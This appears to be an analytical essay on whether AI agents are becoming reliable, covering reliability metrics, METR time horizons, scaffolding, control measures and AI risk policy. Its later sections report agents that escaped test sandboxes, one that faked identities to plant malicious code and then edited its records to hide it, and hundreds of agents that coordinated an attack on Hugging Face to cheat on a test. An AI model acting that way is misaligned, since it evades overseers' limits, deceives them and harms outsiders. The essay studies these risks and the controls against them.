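In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told the conference that reliability had "only increased by five or ten percentage points" while accuracy rose sharply. The table shows a rise of 15 points, and the best agent tested scored 0.87, 18 points above Claude 3 Haiku. Comparing the weakest model with a recent one exaggerates the trend, but the size of the gain also depends on the benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists scores of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench, 10 and 19 points above Claude 3 Haiku. Narayanan's figure therefore fits GAIA better than τ-bench.

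Comparing gains in points also makes the gap between accuracy and reliability look wider than it is, because accuracy had more room to improve. Accuracy started at 17%, 83 points short of a perfect score, while reliability started at 0.69, or 31 points short. GPT-5.5 made up about two thirds of the shortfall in accuracy and about half of the shortfall in reliability, so reliability still lags on this measure, but not dramatically.

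The overall score also depends on how the researchers combined its parts. It gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness was already 0.92 for the oldest model, so a third of the score could hardly rise, and nearly all of GPT-5.5's gain came from predictability. The researchers left safety out for the sensible reason that an average can hide a rare disaster, but safety is also one of the things that improved most. If safety counted as an equal fourth part, GPT-5.5's lead over Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench would grow from 19 points to 24.

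Agents that fail consistently also score high on outcome consistency. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku answered 13% of the questions correctly and scored 0.84 for consistency, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly and scored 0.60. If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency cannot fall below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. An agent's consistency score can therefore drop as it goes from failing almost every task to solving most of them. The researchers meant their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but this one is only partly so, which makes a flat trend in consistency weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems. GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA is still poor, since the benchmark's most accurate agent scored 0.84.

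Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and only one scaffold for each. Changing the scaffold can double a model's accuracy on some benchmarks, so it could plausibly change the model's reliability too. The team plans to repeat the tests with Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that many programmers use. Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look unreliable. When the team removed the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, predictability improved for almost every agent, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

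The researchers fixed their list of metrics before running the experiments, so they did not choose metrics to suit the result. Their best-supported finding is that the parts of reliability improve at different rates, and that discrimination on open-ended tasks has improved little. The single overall figure is much less informative.

### Would enough capability solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that capability guarantees reliability only when an agent is always right, since it is then also perfectly consistent and can report full confidence every time. They are answering the objection that sufficient capability makes it unnecessary to measure reliability separately. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tests, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness, like the two in Narayanan's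 70% example.

The reply is right about hard benchmarks, but companies care about their own tasks, and some of those are now easy for agents. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the programming tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. With so few failures, its outcome consistency on those tasks could not be below 0.97.

Whether 99.4% is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. In the newsletter post that announced the preprint, also titled *New paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unattended work in high-stakes settings at between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach it. They expected the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, so they rejected a straight-line projection that would make agents fully reliable in three years. They acknowledged that this expectation is a judgement,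 and their data cannot test it.

### METR's evidence

METR's measurements, by contrast, seem to show that agents have become more reliable as they became more capable. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in the length of tasks agents could complete mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes". If agents had learned to do longer tasks without becoming more reliable, the length of task they complete 80% of the time should have grown more slowly than the length they complete 50% of the time, but METR describes the two trends as very similar. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quoted METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The figures for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes.

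Much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "reliability". METR's 80% horizon is based on how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. The Princeton metrics mostly measure which attempts fail and whether the agent can recognize its failures. An agent's horizon could double while its remaining failures stayed just as hard to predict.

The two sets of data roughly agree where they overlap. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon. Over six runs per task, that gives an outcome consistency between 0.67 and 0.81, within the range the Princeton team found.

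The horizons have grown much longer since then, and the uncertainty about them has grown too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and for many of them it has only guessed how long a person would need.

The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings of the horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation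 and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success is in the range where small gains in ability raise the horizon a lot, so growth up to that point is weak evidence of greater reliability.

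METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to be similar, but nobody has shown this at the success rates that Kapoor and Narayanan consider necessary for unattended work.

In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised. The Princeton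 results also show larger gains in τ-bench's structured setting than on GAIA's open-ended questions.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

How much reliability an agent needs depends on how its output is used. A bad suggestion wastes some time if a programmer reads the code before using it, but a mistake takes effect at once when an agent answers customers or changes a database unattended. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. They use this distinction to explain how coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability. Programming also has automated tests, which catch many errors before anyone reads the code.

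Air Canada's chatbot told a customer travelling to a family funeral that he could claim a discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that defence and ordered the airline to pay damages.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan offers the rule of thumb that an agent can, for now, have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without supervision. A coding agent supervised by a programmer has the first two. Narayanan objects that companies often turn an assistant into an unattended system just by running it without a user, although the two need different designs. For example, a writing assistant should offer something new each time, which would be a fault in a system that processes refunds.

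Supervision works only if people notice the agent's errors. Rabanser and colleagues warn that fluent answers may lead users to trust agents too much, and checking everything would take up much of the time saved. Supervisors therefore need to know which results to check, and they cannot learn this from an agent with poor discrimination.

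## Can scaffolding make an unreliable model dangerous?

An agent that usually fails can still do harm if it occasionally succeeds at something dangerous. Some researchers worry that people could give an existing model dangerous abilities by adding tools, memory and teams of agents, without further training. Safety tests of the model alone would then understate the risk, and anyone with access to the model could add these later.

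### More ability without new training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues set out this worry in 2023 in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as tools, prompting methods and scaffolds, and estimated how much training compute would have produced the same gain. The estimate was over five times as much for most techniques and over twenty times for some. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern much weaker models and some of the techniques involved a little extra training. But scaffolds still make a large difference on some benchmarks.

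A scaffold can also combine harmless abilities into a harmful system. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of an attacker who sends fraudulent emails to a company's employees. The attacker's program has a model scan social media, pick out people who have posted personal details and write each of them a persuasive message. No single request looks malicious, and the model cannot recognise the harmful plan because it exists only in the attacker's code.

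However, more ability does not always make an agent dangerous. In 2023 an anonymous developer built an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It posted some menacing tweets and did essentially no harm, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply to Kapoor and Narayanan.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's answer

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They deny that this must end in a loss of control, because they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they try to make sure its goals are safe. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather stop AI from gaining that much power. An agent's power comes largely from what its scaffold provides, such as passwords, money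 and permission to change a database.

The critical reply objects that intelligence has always gone together with power, and that an AI can hire people or other AIs to do what it cannot do itself. The reply also rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI cannot meaningfully be more intelligent than people who use AI, since every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. One of its two examples is chess, where teams of humans and computers once beat the best computers, but since about 2013 the human has added nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that chess demands speed, as few other jobs do. But speed does not explain the other example, predicting protein structures, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

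The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it is weakest in computer security, because an agent that is good at breaking into systems can gain access that nobody gave it.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to be careful when they decide how much access an agent gets. A system would have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

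The critical reply argues that AI already has consequential access. The US armed forces use it widely, and many people let it answer emails they haven't read. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so the military example shows a gap in their argument but doesn't refute it. Narayanan's own keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, provides better evidence against the premise. He described companies that "hastily rushed" to automate their work with agents and discovered the costs and legal liabilities afterwards.

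Testing also fails if a system behaves well only while people are watching. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and add defences outside the model. The critical reply doubts that this is an ordinary engineering problem, or that it can certainly be solved.

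Kapoor and Narayanan expect market forces to provide much of the restraint on unreliable systems. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. According to the critical reply, AI companies racing each other have a reason to tolerate errors, and a single failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

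Kapoor and Narayanan's own historical examples show a limit of the market argument. Mines, steamboats and meatpacking plants stayed dangerous until regulation stopped their owners from leaving others to bear the harm from accidents. Markets therefore hold back an unreliable agent only if its failures hurt the company that runs it.

Their last premise is that people can control a system without matching its intelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan do not want a person to approve every action, since that person would soon become a rubber stamp. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security:

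- Give the system only the access that its task requires.
- Monitor it, and stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Make its actions reversible.
- Have simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee the more capable ones.

Most of these controls belong in the scaffold, so the layer that extends a model's abilities is also a good place to limit them.

This optimism rests on the prediction that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed testing it with two narrower predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. According to the critical reply, both are close to refuted. It cites a projection that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information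 about its opponents, won most of its debates with people. But matching the best forecasters is not outperforming them, and losing a debate does little harm to the loser's interests.

### Agents that broke out of tests

In 2026, agents entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents involving its Claude models. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

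Other agents did deceive people. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on an agent that invented several identities during a security test and used them to try to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

The best-known case is an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for a general way to cheat on a test of hacking skills. METR investigated the attack without taking payment from OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected that only a few agents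 had escaped.

These agents were very good at breaking into systems. They were unreliable in a different sense, because they did not respect the limits people had set, and an accuracy score would not reveal that. The people running the tests also made mistakes, either connecting supposedly closed tests to the internet or relying on barriers that failed to keep agents separate.

The incidents count against several of Kapoor and Narayanan's premises. The agents gained access that nobody had granted them during testing, when failures are supposed to be harmless, and much of the harm fell on outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that agents trained to pursue a single, badly specified goal would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test were quite effective.

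The evidence better supports the claim that ordinary controls can work. The UK institute found its agent through a routine security alert, and a correctly configured network would have kept Claude away from outside systems. But these organisations had unusual expertise in AI safety and still made basic mistakes.

The incidents are weaker evidence that scaffolding alone makes old models dangerous. The models were recent, and ChaosGPT, which used an older one, had achieved little with an open-ended goal. New training therefore probably mattered most, although the agents also needed tools and a network connection. To be surer, someone would have to run an older model in the same set-up. At Hugging Face, the agents organised themselves into a team that nobody had designed, so limits on the scaffolds that people build would not have been enough.

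Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essays discussed here before these incidents became public, and Narayanan gave his keynote in the week of the Hugging Face attack. The 2025 essay does mention an agent that "escapes" and copies itself. It treats this as a form of catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developer's or user's intent, and calls such misalignment by far the most speculative risk it discusses. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but they show that agents can escape their limits.

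### Attackers do not have to wait

The argument about cautious organisations does not cover people who want to cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan say so in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They write that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. The danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

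Unreliability is a weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt by an agent to break into a system has an independent 10% chance of working, and that the attacker can see at once whether it has worked. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An airline wouldn't let an agent that fails nine times in ten handle its bookings, but an attacker can ignore the failures.

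The attempts might not be independent, since an agent may always fail against a well-defended system. The attacker can then try 20 different systems, and if each has an independent 10% chance of being vulnerable, the overall chance of success is the same. But if each failed attempt also has a 20% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attack, that chance falls to about 36%. Repetition also helps much less when each attempt is slow and hard to check, as in a biological attack, which requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill.

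### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to absorb and limit harm from misused AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss attackers. Email filters and browser warnings work no matter who or what wrote the message. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend guarding against biological attacks by improving the screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials more closely.

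They find a precedent in programs that automatically search software for flaws. These programs have been far better at this than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. This is at least partly enforceable with nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep powerful AI from spreading further, governments would have to license new models and restrict downloadable ones. That would concentrate the market, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone who depends on it.

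*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) examines whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson, a journalist, agrees with them about jobs but considers AI's risks abnormal, because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. He therefore thinks governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Unforeseen dangers are a problem for resilience, because society can hardly prepare specific defences against them, and also for restrictions, because regulators would need to recognise the danger before a model's release.

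Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites when the internet was new, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also admit that resilience requires coordination among many public bodies, which the US government does badly, and they call the government's record so far "underwhelming".

Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory of slow adoption adds a further problem. If organisations take years to make good use of AI, hospitals will also take years to defend themselves with it, while an attacker can start on the day a model comes out. Resilience alone therefore looks too slow. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They allow that limiting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time. The critical reply grants that their resilience policies may be right even if AI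 is not a normal technology, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about the nature of AI.

One disagreement, over whether to make powerful models widely available, remains hard to resolve. Kapoor and Narayanan cautiously recommend doing so to let defenders use them. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

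### Marcus's call for a recall

In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) called in September for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. The figure in the title came from an Axios report on security incidents at AI companies. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. After further news about Anthropic's agents in October, Marcus wrote that the current generation "simply cannot be trusted". He wanted open-ended agents with internet access taken off the market, like cars with defective brakes, until companies could fix them.

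A year earlier, Marcus had called agents mostly a dud. That is consistent with his view that they are dangerous, since unreliability can make a product both poor and hazardous, as bad brakes do in a car. He had already raised the security risks of agents with the US Senate in May 2023, and in August 2025 he and Nathan Hamiel called coding agents a "security nightmare".

The incidents fit less well with Marcus's view of what agents can do. An imitator without a dependable model of the world might delete a database by mistake, but that description does less to explain how hundreds of agents coordinated a successful attack. Marcus was right that developers could not rely on their agents, but he underestimated how capable the agents would become.

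Taking products off the market would also not have prevented the best-documented incidents, because they happened while developers or evaluators were testing agents. Rules on how companies test agents would address these incidents more directly than a recall.

Such rules should also be easier for Kapoor and Narayanan to accept. They consider a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Testing rules would respond to harm that has already happened and apply to the companies whose agents caused it.

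### AI that improves itself

Narayanan makes one large exception to his optimism. He told an audience in July 2026 that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years, and it expects the resulting models to make any argument about AI's limits irrelevant.

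Narayanan takes the possibility of AI self-improvement seriously but said he is not losing sleep over it. He objects that the term covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes to its own design and a program keeps those that work, which he compared to existing methods of automated tuning. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects self-improvement to help soon with speed, efficiency and other things a computer can check. Creativity is much harder to check, and he thinks AI has a long way to go there. Even a far more capable AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

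The last point is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine. It applies less to computer attacks, which need no clinical trials and whose success is easy to check. If self-improvement works best on tasks like these, dangerous abilities could grow quickly even while most of the economy changes slowly.

Kapoor and Narayanan had conceded in an earlier post that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and called for early warning systems. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. A doubled pace is far short of a runaway loop, and well-specified tasks are where Narayanan expected gains. But the faster pace leaves defenders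 less time to prepare, and outsiders cannot fully judge the warning because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.
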